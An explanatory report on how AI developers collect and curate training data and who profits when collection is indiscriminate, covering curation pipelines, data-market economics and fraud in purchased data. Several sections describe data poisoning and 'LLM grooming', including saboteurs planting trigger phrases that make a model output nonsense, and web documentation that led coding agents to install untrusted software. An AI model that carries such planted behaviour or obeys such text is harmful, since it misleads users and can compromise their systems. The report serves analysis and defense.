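# Who profits from AI developers that buy or scrape data indiscriminately

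## How do AI developers collect data, and who gains when they take everything?

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, learns by predicting the next word across trillions of words of text. Its developer usually takes most of that text from the public web, buys or commissions some, and generates more with earlier models. A developer that takes nearly everything on offer gives some people who write for the web a reason to write for machines instead of human readers. They may want payment, or a chatbot that recommends their product or repeats a political line, and a few want to break the model. How much they can gain depends on how their text reaches the model and what the developer filters out.

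### From web page to model

Commercial developers keep most of their process for collecting and preparing data secret. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle, publishes its own. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports how many documents were left after each main step of preparing web data for the open model of the same name.

AI developers get web pages from crawlers, programs that follow links and save the pages they find. For Olmo 3, the crawler belonged to Common Crawl, a public archive of crawled pages from which developers build many training datasets. A page's owner can ask crawlers to stay away through a file named robots.txt, but crawlers can ignore it. Common Crawl's program saves a page's raw code without running its scripts, so if a site loads its articles by script, the archive stores the page without the article. *Pravda in the pipeline*, a 2026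 audit of Common Crawl by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), found such empty pages where a Chinese-linked network had published its articles.

The saved page then goes through a curation pipeline, the steps that turn raw pages into training data. Software extracts the readable text and drops the surrounding code. Ettinger and colleagues had 252.6 billion documents after this step and cut them to 38.8 billion with filters that needed little compute: a blocklist of spam and adult sites, limits on length, symbols and repetition, a check for common spam phrases, and a language classifier that kept only English.

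The team then removed duplicates. Exact copies made up 67% of the remaining pool, and near-copies made up 23% of what was left after that. Among near-identical versions, the team kept the most recently crawled one, so the surviving bicycle page might well be somebody else's copy. After a final pass cut repeated passages inside documents, 9.7 billion documents remained.

A small program then gave every document a quality score, and the team sorted the pool into 24 topics with 20 quality tiers each. A quality threshold is the score a document must reach to stay in. In one example that Ettinger and colleagues give, the bottom 40% of a topic falls below it, while the top 5% goes into the training data seven times over. A page that scores well can therefore count for more than one page. The final mix drew on 3.15 billion web documents, about one in eighty of the starting number. (That ratio makes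 the pipeline look pickier than it was, because the starting number includes many repeat visits to the same page.)

Pretraining, the first and largest stage, used as many as 5.9 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. About three quarters of the mix came from Common Crawl. A shorter stage then used 100 billion tokens of more carefully chosen material. Finally, post-training turned the pretrained model into an assistant, using smaller and more controlled sets of worked examples, comparisons between better and worse answers, and problems whose solutions a program can check.

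The big commercial models are trained on similar data. According to OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the company used more than 10 trillion tokens of text, including Common Crawl, pages from its own crawler GPTBot, private datasets from third parties, conversations with users of its products, and synthetic text from its earlier models. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 5, lists much the same sources, plus "acquired physical texts".

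### Two other ways in

Developers can also buy data that crawlers can't reach. SimpleClosure, a company that winds down failed startups, offers their code and internal workspace records to buyers that include AI labs. Its platform has handled more than 150 such deals, according to a Newsroom America digest, *MIT Technology Review Reports Rise of Startup Data Sales to AI Labs* (2026). The digest also reports that Google paid $10 million in August for the records of the bankrupt Spirit Airlines, including 100 million emails. Another buyer, Surge AI, uses company archives to build environments where AI agents practice office tasks. Such data is used in the later stages of training, where datasets are far smaller and each document makes up a larger share.

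In retrieval, the system looks up web pages when a user asks a question and draws on them for its answer. This involves no training. OpenAI uses GPTBot to gather training data, OAI-SearchBot to build the search index, and ChatGPT-User to open a page when a user's question calls for it. A site owner can allow OAI-SearchBot and block GPTBot. Search can also deliver new pages to users much sooner than training can. OpenAI's training crawl for GPT-6 Astra ended around May 2026 and the model came out in September, so a page published in July could reach its users through search but not through that crawl.

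They differ even more when something goes wrong. If a chatbot keeps citing a bad site, the developer can at least block the domain so that later answers don't draw on it. Blocking doesn't undo what has already happened, which matters more now that AI agents act on what they read. *Something changed in how AI gets fed* (Lorica, 2026) describes documentation on more than 100 websites that led coding agents to install software whose ownership nobody could establish. A blocked publisher can also register another domain.

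Text used in training has no such switch. Each passage slightly adjusts an enormous set of numbers, and the influence of any one page ends up spread among them. Researchers call attempts to remove that influence "machine unlearning". *Position* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026) argues for a strict meaning: the altered model should be indistinguishable, or nearly so, from one retrained from scratch without the unwanted data. Developers can rarely achieve an exact match for large models. They can more easily teach the model to refuse certain questions or filter its output, but neither removes the influence. The paper cites work in which a little extra training, or merely compressing the model, brought back supposedly forgotten information.

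DFRLab concludes that a full retrain is the only fix. That is close to right for removing the data's influence, but it seems too strong if the developer only wants the model to stop saying something, since a filter may be enough. Retraining is expensive. Ettinger and colleagues estimate that the largest version of Olmo 3, which is small by commercial standards, cost $2.75 million to train, using 1,024 high-end chips for about 56 days.

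### What "indiscriminate" means

An indiscriminate policy accepts data with little regard to its source or quality. A developer can be strict about one and lax about the other. For example, *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) describes a training collection made only of public-domain and openly licensed text, but it sets an "extremely low threshold" on the quality score for web pages, just enough to remove noise.

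There is no evidence that any large developer trains on wholly unfiltered data. In OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* the company lists hate speech, adult content, spam and sites that aggregate personal information among the things its filters remove. Anthropic reports that it used deduplication and classification on the data for Claude Fable 5. So the matter is one of degree, and the degrees lie far apart. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *CuraWeb*, ran two sets of rules over the same 39.1 billion documents. The conventional set kept 32.6% of them and their own looser set kept 87.3%. (They then put a stricter, model-based filter behind the loose rules, which took out almost a third of what had got through.)

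Nobody outside the big companies can say where on that range they sit. The EU's AI Act requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, and the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) in Dublin grades them. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (AIAL, 2026) reported that no developer had named the specific websites it crawled, and that most of those using well-known datasets such as Common Crawl did not state which version. AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency* has since counted 80 summaries, with 46 models still lacking one. GPT-6 Astra's summary gets a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness.

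Developers have decent reasons to collect broadly, most obviously that pretraining needs a lot of text. Ettinger and colleagues considered a source for pretraining only if it could supply enough text to make a difference, and few sources other than the open web can.

Strict filters also throw out rare subjects. One common rule, meant to catch garbled text, rejects pages with too few alphabetic characters, and Li and colleagues found that it also rejected pages full of mathematical formulas. A small model trained on their broader collection beat models trained on well-known filtered collections by 1.8% on average. The researchers had also changed the deduplication and sampling, so the gain can't be attributed to the looser rules alone.

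Languages other than English raise the same problem on a larger scale. *FineWeb2* (2025) describes a second dataset built from the documents in Common Crawl that failed an English test, about 60% of the total. A developer who wants a model that can handle Basque or Breton, two languages that Anthropic says it deliberately includes, has to be less selective than one who wants only English.

Checking the data also takes a lot of work. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) describes training datasets as too large for humans to scrutinise. At one minute per document, one person would need more than 18,000 years to read Olmo 3's 9.7 billion documents. Even machine checking needs shortcuts, so Li and colleagues had a large model, GPT-4o, grade 500,000 documents, then trained a much smaller model to imitate those grades and used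 it on the billions that remained.

### Who gains, and when

The people who might exploit indiscriminate data collection differ mainly in who pays them, which determines what has to happen before they gain anything.

| Adversary | Who pays | Gains when the developer accepts the data? | Gains when the model changes? | Gains when an answer cites the page? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seller | The developer | Yes | No | No |
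| Content farm | Advertisers | No | No | Yes, if readers click through |
| Marketer | Customers, through sales | No | Yes | Yes |
| Influence operation | A sponsor | Only if the sponsor pays by volume | Yes | Yes |
| Saboteur | Nobody | No | Yes | Rarely |

Sellers get their money when the developer accepts the data, so its effect on the model matters to them only because a disappointed buyer may not return. Most sellers are presumably honest, and the emails sold from a bankrupt airline, for example, are real. A seller becomes an adversary by padding the data or misdescribing it.

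A content farm, a site that publishes large amounts of cheap text to earn advertising or referral money, needs human visitors because crawlers don't buy anything or click on ads. Being included in a training dataset may even hurt the farm, since a model trained on its text can answer questions without sending anyone to the site. The farm benefits when a model cites it with a link. It could also profit from crawling itself if developers start paying for each page they crawl. Lorica describes a system, still in closed testing, that responds to a crawler with a price for access, which would let content farms sell access to their pages.

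Marketers want AI systems to recommend their products, and care little how that happens. Retrieval is the quicker way, and Lorica reports sites with hundreds of thousands of pages designed to serve as evidence for AI recommendations. Influence operations work in much the same way, but often for a government, and they measure success by changes in belief rather than sales. Researchers call publishing text to influence what language models say "LLM grooming". A contractor whose sponsor pays by the page might profit even if no model ever uses the text.

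Saboteurs want the model itself to fail. Graf and colleagues give the examples of a model that produces harmful material on request and one that answers certain phrases with nonsense so that users can't learn about a topic. A citation in a single answer does little to help saboteurs.

An indiscriminate policy therefore helps the seller directly, but helps the marketer, the influence operation and the saboteur only in part. Graf and colleagues break the inclusion probability, the chance that one attempt to plant text puts that text in a training dataset, into three factors: whether the attacker can get the text onto a page, whether the crawler and text extraction capture it, and whether it passes the filters. Loose filters make it more likely to pass. Those three still need the model to behave differently afterwards, unless they go through retrieval.

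### Fraud, spam and poisoning

An accusation of any of these three needs its own proof, though people often lump them together as "bad data". For example, a broker might sell ten thousand machine-written phone reviews, all praising one brand, as the work of real customers.

To prove that the sale was fraudulent, the buyer must show that the broker described the reviews falsely and took money on that description. The evidence for this is in contracts and provenance (the record of where data came from and who made it), so nobody needs to examine a model. If the same reviews had just appeared on a website, they would be spam, even if whoever posted them wasn't thinking of AI. The proof would then be the number of pages and how worthless they were to a reader.

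Data poisoning means adding material to training data to change how the trained model behaves. Proving an attempt requires evidence of purpose, while proving success requires evidence that the text reached the training data and changed the model's behaviour. Finding the text in a public archive is not enough to show that it did either. Common Crawl saved nearly 10,000 pages from one Russian propaganda site during 2023, yet when DFRLab prompted a large Meta model with the openings of the site's articles, the model did not reproduce them. Even word-for-word recall would not have shown that the model's outputs had come to favour the site's claims. The cleanest test is to train models with known amounts of planted text and then measure what their outputs favour, as Graf and colleagues did with pairs of rival companies, but outsiders can't run that test on a commercial model.

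## Why does a buyer who cannot check quality attract bad data?

The broker with ten thousand machine-written phone reviews can sell them only as long as buyers can't tell them from real ones. *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) explains what happens in such a market, using second-hand cars as the example. A car's owner knows whether it is good or a lemon, American slang for a defective car. Buyers know only the average quality of used cars, so good and bad cars sell for the same price. That price is too low for the good cars, so their owners tend to keep them. The cars left on sale are then worse on average, buyers offer less, and the owners of middling cars withdraw too. Economists use the term adverse selection for this tendency of bad goods to drive out good ones when buyers can't tell them apart.

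The market can collapse completely. In Akerlof's numerical example (reading his units as thousands of dollars), the values owners place on their cars are spread evenly from nothing to $2,000, and each car is worth 50% more to a buyer. Every car should therefore change hands. But at a price of $1,000, only owners who value their cars at less than that will sell. Their cars are worth $500 on average to them and $750 to a buyer, who therefore won't pay $1,000. At a price of $750, the average falls to $375 for owners and about $560 for a buyer, who again won't pay the price. The same happens at every lower price, so no cars are sold.

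Akerlof argued that sellers have little incentive to offer better goods when buyers judge by average quality. A seller who does so raises the average slightly, which mostly benefits the other sellers. He also argued that dishonesty costs more than what cheated buyers lose, because it drives out honest trade as well.

### The same argument with text

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer buys text in lots. Half the lots on offer are genuine, worth $10 each to the developer and costing $6 to make. The other half are machine-written, worth nothing, and cost $0.10 each to make. A developer that can't tell them apart will pay at most $5 per lot, their average value. Genuine sellers would lose at least $1 per lot at that price, so they leave. Only machine-written lots remain, and a developer that understands this pays nothing for them. The developer and the genuine sellers therefore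 lose the $4 gain they could have shared on each genuine lot.

The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Markets with Asymmetric Information* (2001), a background paper for the Nobel prize that Akerlof shared, shows that, in general, good sellers leave when they value their goods at more than the average lot is worth to the buyer. In the invented market, that happens once fewer than 60% of lots are genuine. The Academy's example holds the shares of good and bad fixed, which is reasonable for cars but much less so for text. Anyone with a language model can make more fakes for as long as they sell, so the genuine share may fall even if it starts at 90%.

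A less careful developer might pay $8 for every lot without working out their average value. Genuine sellers then stay and earn $2 per lot, but sellers of fakes earn $7.90. The developer loses $3 on the average lot at first, and more as the $7.90 profit draws more people into selling fakes.

Scraping amounts to paying nothing for data. *Market Design for AI* (2026) models a market in which low prices for training data drive out original creators and leave those whose work resembles what is already there. The original creators don't return in the model, even though scarcity might be expected to raise the price of their work. Without them, even an infinite supply of similar material can't raise the AI system's precision above a fixed limit. This can happen even if everyone is honest. Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *Fairshare Data Pricing for Large Language Models*, likewise found that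 a buyer who underpays gains in the short run and loses later as sellers drop out. But they assumed that underpaid sellers drop out, and that both sides can see an estimate of what each dataset is worth, which means the buyer doesn't have Akerlof's problem.

Real data markets haven't collapsed, as SimpleClosure's 150-odd deals show. Akerlof expected institutions to develop in response to the problem, and he named guarantees, brand names and licences. A brand helps partly because a disappointed customer can stop buying from it. The Academy's paper adds a test from Michael Spence's research on signalling: a signal works only if it costs a bad seller sufficiently more than a good one. A faker can claim that "all text is human-written" for free, so the claim doesn't help the buyer judge quality. In Joseph Stiglitz's work on screening, the uninformed side instead offers terms that only the right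 people will accept.

### Why data is harder to trade than a car

Letting a customer try out data is riskier than letting one test-drive a car, because the customer may keep a copy. As the economist Kenneth Arrow wrote in 1962, in a passage *Raziel* (2018) quotes, the buyer doesn't know what information is worth until he has it, and by then he has "acquired it without cost". A developer therefore has to choose data before it gets full access, as *DAVED* (2024) explains. *Raziel* proposes secure computation, in which software calculates something about the data without revealing it. That could solve the copying problem, provided the developer knows what to calculate.

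*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, points out that data is costly to create but free to copy, and that buyers can resell it. So a broker may be offering text that somebody else wrote and that other brokers also have.

Even a developer with full access to a dataset can't easily tell how it will affect a model. *Designing DSIC Mechanisms for Data Sharing* (Ayyoubzadeh, Shahnazari et al., 2025) notes that it is hard to know how much a dataset helps without training on it, which is expensive, and that adding data doesn't always improve a model. By the time the developer finds out, it can't return the data, because the influence of text is hard to remove from a trained model. Small trials are of limited help. *DAVED* reports that common methods for valuing data overfit when the test set is small, meaning that they pick data that suits those particular test questions and little else.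 In the worst case, the result is no better than throwing away all the purchased data and training on the test set.

Finally, a dataset's value depends on what the buyer already has. *Selling Training Data* (Huang, Zhao and Zhong, 2024) illustrates this with two companies whose safety classifiers are both right 70% of the time when safe and harmful responses are equally common. Company A's classifier wrongly flags 20 of every 100 safe responses and misses 40 of every 100 harmful ones. Company B's wrongly flags 16 and misses 44. Data that fixed only the wrongful flags would raise A's accuracy by ten points and B's by eight.

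The value of a dataset also depends on how the buyer combines it with its own classifier. Huang and colleagues consider a dataset that corrects 55% of wrongful flags and every missed harmful response. Used in the ordinary way, it brings A's accuracy to 95.5%. But A could first set its classifier to flag nothing, which lowers its accuracy to 50% and makes all its errors missed harmful responses. The dataset corrects every one of those, so A reaches 100%. A seller can't see the buyer's classifier or how the buyer will use the data. In the extreme case, even genuine text is worth nothing to a developer that has already crawled it.

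### Paying only for lots that pass

If the developer in the invented market offers $8 a lot but pays only for lots that pass a check, a seller's expected profit is $8 times the chance of passing, minus the cost of making the lot. For a fake, this is $8 × (1 − d) − $0.10, where d is the share of fakes that the check catches. Faking stays profitable until d reaches 98.75%. A check that catches 90% of fakes still leaves the faker an expected profit of 70 cents on each lot, which cost 10 cents to make.

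This is because a caught faker loses only the ten cents. If the developer also demands a $40 deposit, which a caught seller forfeits, the expected profit on a fake becomes $7.90 − $48 × d. That turns negative once the check catches more than about 16.5% of fakes. But honest sellers also forfeit the deposit when the check rejects a genuine lot by mistake. If that happens to a share r of their lots, they make an average of $2 − $48 × r per lot, and they leave once r passes about 4.2%.

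| Terms (invented example) | Fakes stop paying once the check catches | Honest sellers leave once it wrongly rejects |
|---|---|---|
| $8, no check | Never | Never |
| $8 if the lot passes | 98.75% of fakes | 25% of genuine lots |
| $8 if it passes, $40 forfeit if not | 16.5% | 4.2% |
| $9 if it passes, $40 forfeit if not | 18.2% | 6.1% |

At a price of $8, the catch rate needed to stop fakes is 3.95 times the error rate that drives out honest sellers, with or without the forfeit. Each seller's break-even rate is their margin divided by the sum of the price and the forfeit, so the forfeit cancels out of the ratio. A bigger forfeit therefore can't make a check work if it barely distinguishes fakes from real data. A higher price helps somewhat. At $9 the ratio falls to about three, because honest sellers have more margin to absorb mistakes.

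The deposit lets the developer deter fakes while checking fewer lots. Suppose a check catches 90% of fakes and wrongly rejects 2% of genuine lots. With the $40 forfeit, the developer can audit one lot in five at random. That catches 18% of fakes, enough to make sellers lose an average of 74 cents on each fake they submit, while honest sellers still make about $1.81 per lot instead of $2. Without the forfeit, the same check wouldn't stop fakes even if the developer ran it on every lot.

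Padding genuine data with fake data is harder to stop than selling wholly fake data. Akerlof mentions Indian housewives picking through bazaar rice for stones that someone had deliberately added, matched to the rice in colour and shape. A data seller who makes 30% of each lot by machine saves $1.77. Under the $8 and $40 terms, this is profitable unless it raises the rejection rate by about 3.7 percentage points or more, and a lot that is 70% genuine may well pass a check designed to spot wholly fake ones.

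The arithmetic also leaves out some practical problems. A deposit of five times the price shuts out honest sellers without cash. If the developer tries to collect the money afterwards instead of holding it in advance, a dishonest seller can avoid paying by trading through a company with no assets. The calculation treats each lot's chance of passing as independent, but a faker who finds a method that passes can reuse it. And a developer that runs the check itself and keeps copies of rejected lots can get good data without paying by rejecting it, so honest sellers might reasonably want a neutral checker.

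### An auction with a check after delivery

The invented market has one price and two kinds of lot. *Buying Data of Unknown Quality* (Hu, Wainwright and Bates, 2026) treats a more general case, where many sellers differ in both their costs and the quality of their data, and the buyer knows neither. The buyer wants to estimate one number, such as how often people agree with the labels a program gives to photographs. A single number, V, measures how noisy each seller's samples are. The squared error with n samples is about V/n, so a lower V means better data.

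Their auction ranks sellers by price times V, which is the price per unit of information. In another invented example, seller A asks $2 a sample with a V of 10, and seller B asks $1 with a V of 30. A scores 20 and B scores 30, so A wins despite its higher price per sample. To get the error down to 0.1, the buyer needs 100 samples from A, costing $200, or 300 from B, costing $300.

The buyer then pays A at B's score, a rule known as second-score payment. A gets 30/10, or $3 a sample, which makes its information as expensive as B's. At that price, the buyer chooses the quantity that best balances error against cost, say 100 samples for $300. A's bid affects whether it wins but not what it receives, so A can't gain by misstating its costs. Bidding above cost risks losing a profitable sale, and bidding below cost risks winning an unprofitable one. Hu and colleagues prove that honest bidding is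 always at least as good as any other bid, provided the buyer knows each seller's quality.

The auction fails if the buyer doesn't know each seller's V. If A claims a V of 5 instead of 10, each sample seems to carry twice the information, so under the rules the buyer purchases 50 samples at $6 each. A still gets $300 but spends $100 instead of $200, and the buyer ends up with twice the error it expected.

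Hu and colleagues therefore add a check after delivery. The buyer estimates V from the samples, and if the estimate is worse than the claim, it voids the contract and pays nothing. A perfect check would make honesty the seller's best strategy again, but real checks are noisy, so the buyer's strictness matters a great deal. If the buyer rejects whenever the estimate is worse than the claim, an honest seller will be rejected about half the time by chance. An honest A would then expect half of $300, or $150, against costs of $200, and would do better not to sell.

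A lenient check fails a seller only when the estimate is worse than the claim by more than chance would easily explain. If it fails honest sellers 5% of the time, A expects $285 against $200, so it takes part. The check still hurts sellers who exaggerate. If the samples follow a bell curve, an A that claimed a V of 5 would pass only about one time in ten and lose around $70 on average.

The formal result applies to large purchases. As the number of samples grows, each seller has a nearly honest report that earns almost as much as any other report could. The seller slightly understates its quality as a safety margin and asks a slightly higher price to cover the remaining risk of an unfair rejection. Both adjustments shrink towards zero. The buyer then does about as well as if it knew every seller's quality, although it still pays for the gap between the best seller and the runner-up. The proof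 requires that costs and qualities lie within known limits, that sellers are not right at the upper limits, and that estimates of V converge to its true value as the number of samples grows.

Hu and colleagues also simulated ten sellers of labelled photographs, where quality meant the number of people who had independently labelled each photograph. A seller could claim ten opinions but deliver two people's answers copied five times. With no check, sellers did best by exaggerating as much as possible. They understated their quality considerably under a strict check but only a little under the lenient one. With the lenient check, their claims approached the truth much faster as the buyer put more weight on accuracy. The lenient check also kept more sellers in the market, for the same reason that honest sellers in the $8 example can't tolerate many wrongful rejections.

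Some of the assumptions look fragile for text. In this auction, a seller's only penalty is the wasted cost of producing the data, and the proof assumes that cost stays above some minimum. Machine-written text costs next to nothing, which is how the 98.75% came about. Hu and colleagues also assume that each seller's quality is fixed and that the samples are honest, if noisy, measurements of the right thing. Someone who invented numbers could make them agree closely enough to pass a check on noise and still give the buyer the wrong answer.

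### Free samples

*Signaling in Data Markets via Free Samples* (Ananthakrishnan, Fallah and Jordan, 2026) shows that a seller with good data won't necessarily give some away to prove its quality. In the paper's model, each seller commits to a number of free samples before learning how good its data will be for the next buyer. The buyer updates its opinion of each seller based on how noisy the samples are, then buys from only one of them through an auction.

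Giving away samples can backfire for a seller. If the samples are noisy, the buyer goes elsewhere, and if they are clean, the seller is more likely to win the sale but the buyer needs less data. The amount the buyer purchases is proportional to the standard deviation it expects, so if good samples cut the expected variance to a quarter, the order halves. When the difference between good and bad data is large enough, these risks can outweigh the advantage, and there is an equilibrium in which no seller offers samples. This can happen with any number of sellers.

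Competition can still overcome sellers' reluctance to give away samples. With other conditions fixed, once there are enough sellers, they all give away as many samples as the rules allow. A seller that holds back then has little chance of being picked, because at least one of its many rivals will almost certainly look good and charge a low price. At intermediate numbers of sellers, simulations found some markets with several possible equilibria, including ones where every seller gives away a moderate amount.

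All of this assumes that sellers can't choose which samples to show. That is a strong assumption for text, because a broker can easily put its hundred best documents in the sample. The developer could instead pick the documents itself, at random. Hu and colleagues suggest a related approach as future work, in which the buyer would ask for a pilot dataset before the sale and then test whether the delivered data resembles it.

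### Paying for contribution, or for agreement

A buyer could also pay for results. A leave-one-out payment is based on the difference between a model trained with the seller's data and one trained without it. A Shapley payment averages that difference over every possible combination of the other sellers. *From Fairness to Truthfulness* (Fan, Rotello and Karimireddy, 2025) shows that both rules give sellers a reason to lie about their costs.

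In Fan and colleagues' model, the buyer uses the sellers' stated costs to decide how much data to take from each, so when one seller changes its stated cost, the buyer also changes its purchases from the others. A leave-one-out payment credits the seller with the resulting change in the model's performance but doesn't charge it for what the other sellers' data costs. As a result, a seller can generally earn more by misstating its cost. The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves payment, a standard rule from auction theory, fixes this by deducting the cost of the other sellers' data. Fan and colleagues prove that another standard rule, the Myerson payment, is the cheapest one that keeps sellers truthful, and that the two payments are equal when nothing restricts how the buyer divides its purchases.

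Fan and colleagues consider only lies about costs. They assume that everyone knows how much each seller's data improves the model, so their result does not directly cover fake data. But paying sellers by contribution also causes problems when data is copied. Suppose two sellers offer identical text, and the first copy is worth $10 to the buyer while a second adds nothing. A leave-one-out rule pays each seller nothing, since removing either one's copy makes no difference, while a Shapley rule pays each $5. If one seller uploads the file again from a second account, the Shapley rule splits the $10 three ways, and that seller collects $6.67.

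Ayyoubzadeh and colleagues propose an auction for language-model data. It divides each seller's stated cost by a quality score and an estimate of how much the data helps, then buys from the sellers with the lowest results until the budget runs out. They prove that the auction makes sellers truthful, but they start from a quality score that the buyer can audit, computed automatically from things like cleanliness, variety, novelty and labelling. This avoids most of the difficulty, because machine-written text can be clean, varied, new and well labelled, and a seller who knows the formula can produce text that scores well.

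Peer prediction is meant to work without such a score. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed it in 2005 for cases where nobody can look up the right answer. Suppose a developer hires several people to judge whether messages are rude, and pays each of them according to how well their answer predicts another person's answer about the same message. Someone who finds a message rude has some evidence that others will too, so they can expect to earn more by answering honestly, as long as the others are honest. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) applies the idea to evaluating and training language models. Its proof relies on a basic fact of information theory, that distorting one's own answer can't make it more informative about everyone else's.

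*Theorist Toolbox* (2026) describes two weak points in peer prediction. The answers have to be related through something that people actually observe. Honesty is also only one of several equilibria, and some of the others tell the buyer nothing but pay annotators just as well. If every annotator asks the same chatbot, their answers will agree and they will all be rewarded. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (Zhang, Pennock and colleagues, 2025) adds that the usual guarantees hold only on average, for people who value each extra point of score equally. A developer that pays a bonus above some cutoff, or bans anyone below it, breaks that assumption. The paper offers a scheme that holds up better, but its guarantee covers only questions with two possible answers.

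### Sellers who want more than the price

These models fit best where a buyer has one measurable goal. A developer buying labels for photographs is close to having one, and can test the labels against a reference set. A developer buying text for a general assistant wants it to help with law, cooking, Basque grammar and much else, including uses nobody has thought of yet, so no single V describes the goal. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that a buyer with several goals may do better to buy from several sellers, but they leave designing such an auction for later.

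They also assume that sellers want only money, which excludes marketers, propagandists and saboteurs. Suppose a sponsor in the invented market pays a seller an extra $50 for every planted lot the developer accepts. With the $40 forfeit in place, the check has to catch about 59% of those lots instead of 16.5%. An auction may make this worse, because a sponsored seller can afford to bid below cost and the auction favours the lowest price per unit of information.

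Such a seller could even deliver mostly good data. It could spend $6 on a genuine lot, add one planted page, and collect both the $8 and the sponsor's money. A quality check would find very little wrong, because the rest of the lot is genuine.

A developer has even less power to penalize bad data when it scrapes text. It has no contract with the publisher of a web page, so it can't withhold a payment or keep a deposit. It can only leave the page out of its dataset, in which case the publisher loses at most what it spent to put the page up.

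## How much fake or machine-written data is sold to AI developers?

Nobody outside the data trade knows how much of the data AI developers buy is fake, and the companies in it may not know either. The few published figures mostly cover fakes that someone caught or suspected, and they range from about 7% to 95%, depending on who counted and what they counted. Prices are easier to find, and they show how much a successful faker could earn.

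### What the data costs

Company archives bring the largest sums. In August 2026, Google won the auction for Spirit Airlines' internal data with a $10 million bid, against $7.5 million from Mercor, a company that supplies training data to AI labs. Huxiu's *Spirit Airlines破产后内部数据被Google千万美元收购用于AI训练* (2026) puts the price at 1.67 cents a message, counting about 100 million emails and 500 million Microsoft Teams messages. But SmarterArticles' *Your Commits Are for Sale* (2026) cites a court filing from November that listed about 1.9 billion emails and 664 million Teams items, which would lower the price to about 0.4 cents each, with 91 million office files and 30 million lines of code included. The two email counts differ by a factor of 19, so outsiders can't be sure how much data Google was buying.

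Privacy concerns delayed the sale until November. The flight attendants' union objected, 121 federal lawmakers criticised the deal, and Google agreed to leave out medical records, drug-test results and disciplinary files. An independent assessor must also review the data after Google runs its process for removing identities. A bankruptcy judge approved the sale on November 17, as Smalley (2026) reported in *Judge signs off on sale of Spirit Airlines' data to Google*. The emails are almost certainly genuine, because about 17,000 people worked at Spirit until it stopped flying in May and a court supervised the sale.

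Few people can vouch for the contents of a failed startup's archive. Such archives usually sell for between $10,000 and $100,000, according to Heise's *Lucrative internal data*, which cites *Forbes*. One liquidation firm had taken in more than $1 million for almost 100 of them, which puts the average near the bottom of that range. *MIT Technology Review Reports Rise of Startup Data Sales to AI Labs* describes Keelan Miskell, who closed a crypto startup in 2026. Miskell got roughly $25,000 for the code and expected about $15,000 more for the company's files and messages. SimpleClosure brokered the sale, and its chief executive says 47% of its deals now include code or data.

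Startups that are still worth something can get higher offers. Mercor offered up to $300,000 for the internal records of Warmly, a maker of AI agents, eight days after Warmly announced that the software company HubSpot would buy it. Warmly's founder refused. iFeng's *报价30万美元！AI开始“吃”倒闭公司的聊天记录了* (2026) reports the offer and also reports that the data broker Protege had handled at least $100 million of deals by mid-August, up from about $30 million in the same period of 2025.

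Buyers want these archives because they show how people get work done. In iFeng's example, an IT ticket records that an employee can't log in, engineers discuss the cause on Slack, an email gives the solution, and GitHub holds the changed code. An AI agent can learn from the whole sequence. Nick Heiner, who leads this work at Surge AI, told *MIT Technology Review* that one company's chat archive can be more valuable than another's chats, email and calendars combined if its conversations have enough variety and depth.

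A forger with a good language model could supply variety and depth too, but would have to make the tickets, messages and code consistent with each other. Reporters covering these sales haven't described a padded archive, but they have also written little about how a buyer would detect one. No company has released tests that compare training on real archives with training on the alternatives, so it is unclear how much a buyer loses by getting a fake one.

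SpaceX has also discussed buying customer records from defunct startups to train its Grok models, according to *SpaceX weighs buying data from troubled startups to train its AI models* (Constantin, 2026). In a June 2026 pilot, Google invited some Android developers to sell it the code of their apps and archived projects. The deal was non-exclusive, so developers could sell the same code to others. Nobody outside the pilot knows how much Google offered to pay.

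Genuine archives also carry a legal risk that fake ones don't. *Politicians Scrambling to Ban Companies From Training AI on Your Work Emails* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a Washington state bill that would prohibit employers from selling workplace records, even with names removed. The ban might not apply to invented archives, because they contain no real workers' messages. If such laws spread and buyers don't get better at detecting fakes, sellers of real records may leave the market to sellers of invented ones.

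Individuals can sell their work documents as well. Columbia Journalism Review's *An AI company wanted to buy my reporting notes* describes an offer from Handshake, a job-search platform that also recruits people to train AI. Handshake would pay a journalist $1,000 for the complete record of one story, from the pitch and interview transcripts to the drafts and any correction. Each set needed at least fifty documents, three file types and a variety of lengths, so the pay was at most $20 a document.

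Those conditions are easy to check by counting, but someone could meet them just as easily by having a chatbot generate the notes and drafts that might have led to a published article. Handshake may do further checks after delivery, and a journalist who sells real notes has a reputation to lose.

Developers also pay for annotation, in which workers write, label or grade examples for a model. The same article mentions a listing that offered journalists up to $110 an hour to evaluate AI-written news. Handshake's AI-training division reached $1 billion in gross revenue within fifteen months. Using a chatbot to do the job in a few minutes mostly gives an hourly worker free time, but it multiplies the earnings of a worker paid per task.

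### Kled and the black screens

The market for personal photos and videos is older. *Inside Big Tech's underground race to buy AI training data*, a Reuters report from the first years of the boom, describes a buyer who wanted more than a billion videos, more than the photo-hosting site Photobucket had. Kled, a startup, tries to meet that kind of demand by paying people to upload photos, videos and recordings through its app, then selling them to companies and AI labs.

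Kled claims about 200,000 contributors and 3 million uploads a day, an average of 15 per contributor, according to *Data Startup Kled Flees Nigeria After 95% of Uploads Flagged as Fraudulent* (Sakwa, 2026). Payouts depend on the volume and quality of the uploads. Its datasets include medical data, urban travel and first-person footage.

On May 4, 2026, four months after Kled's app left beta testing, founder Avi Patel announced that the company had withdrawn from Nigeria. Patel wrote that several months of uploads from the country had shown "a ≈95% fraud rate", with users sending "black screens, duplicate photos, internet generated images, AI generated images" instead of real data. Pluboard's *Data startup Kled exits Nigeria citing widespread fraud and fake IDs* reports that the company put the rate below 10% in Malaysia, Indonesia and the Philippines, where it had many more users.

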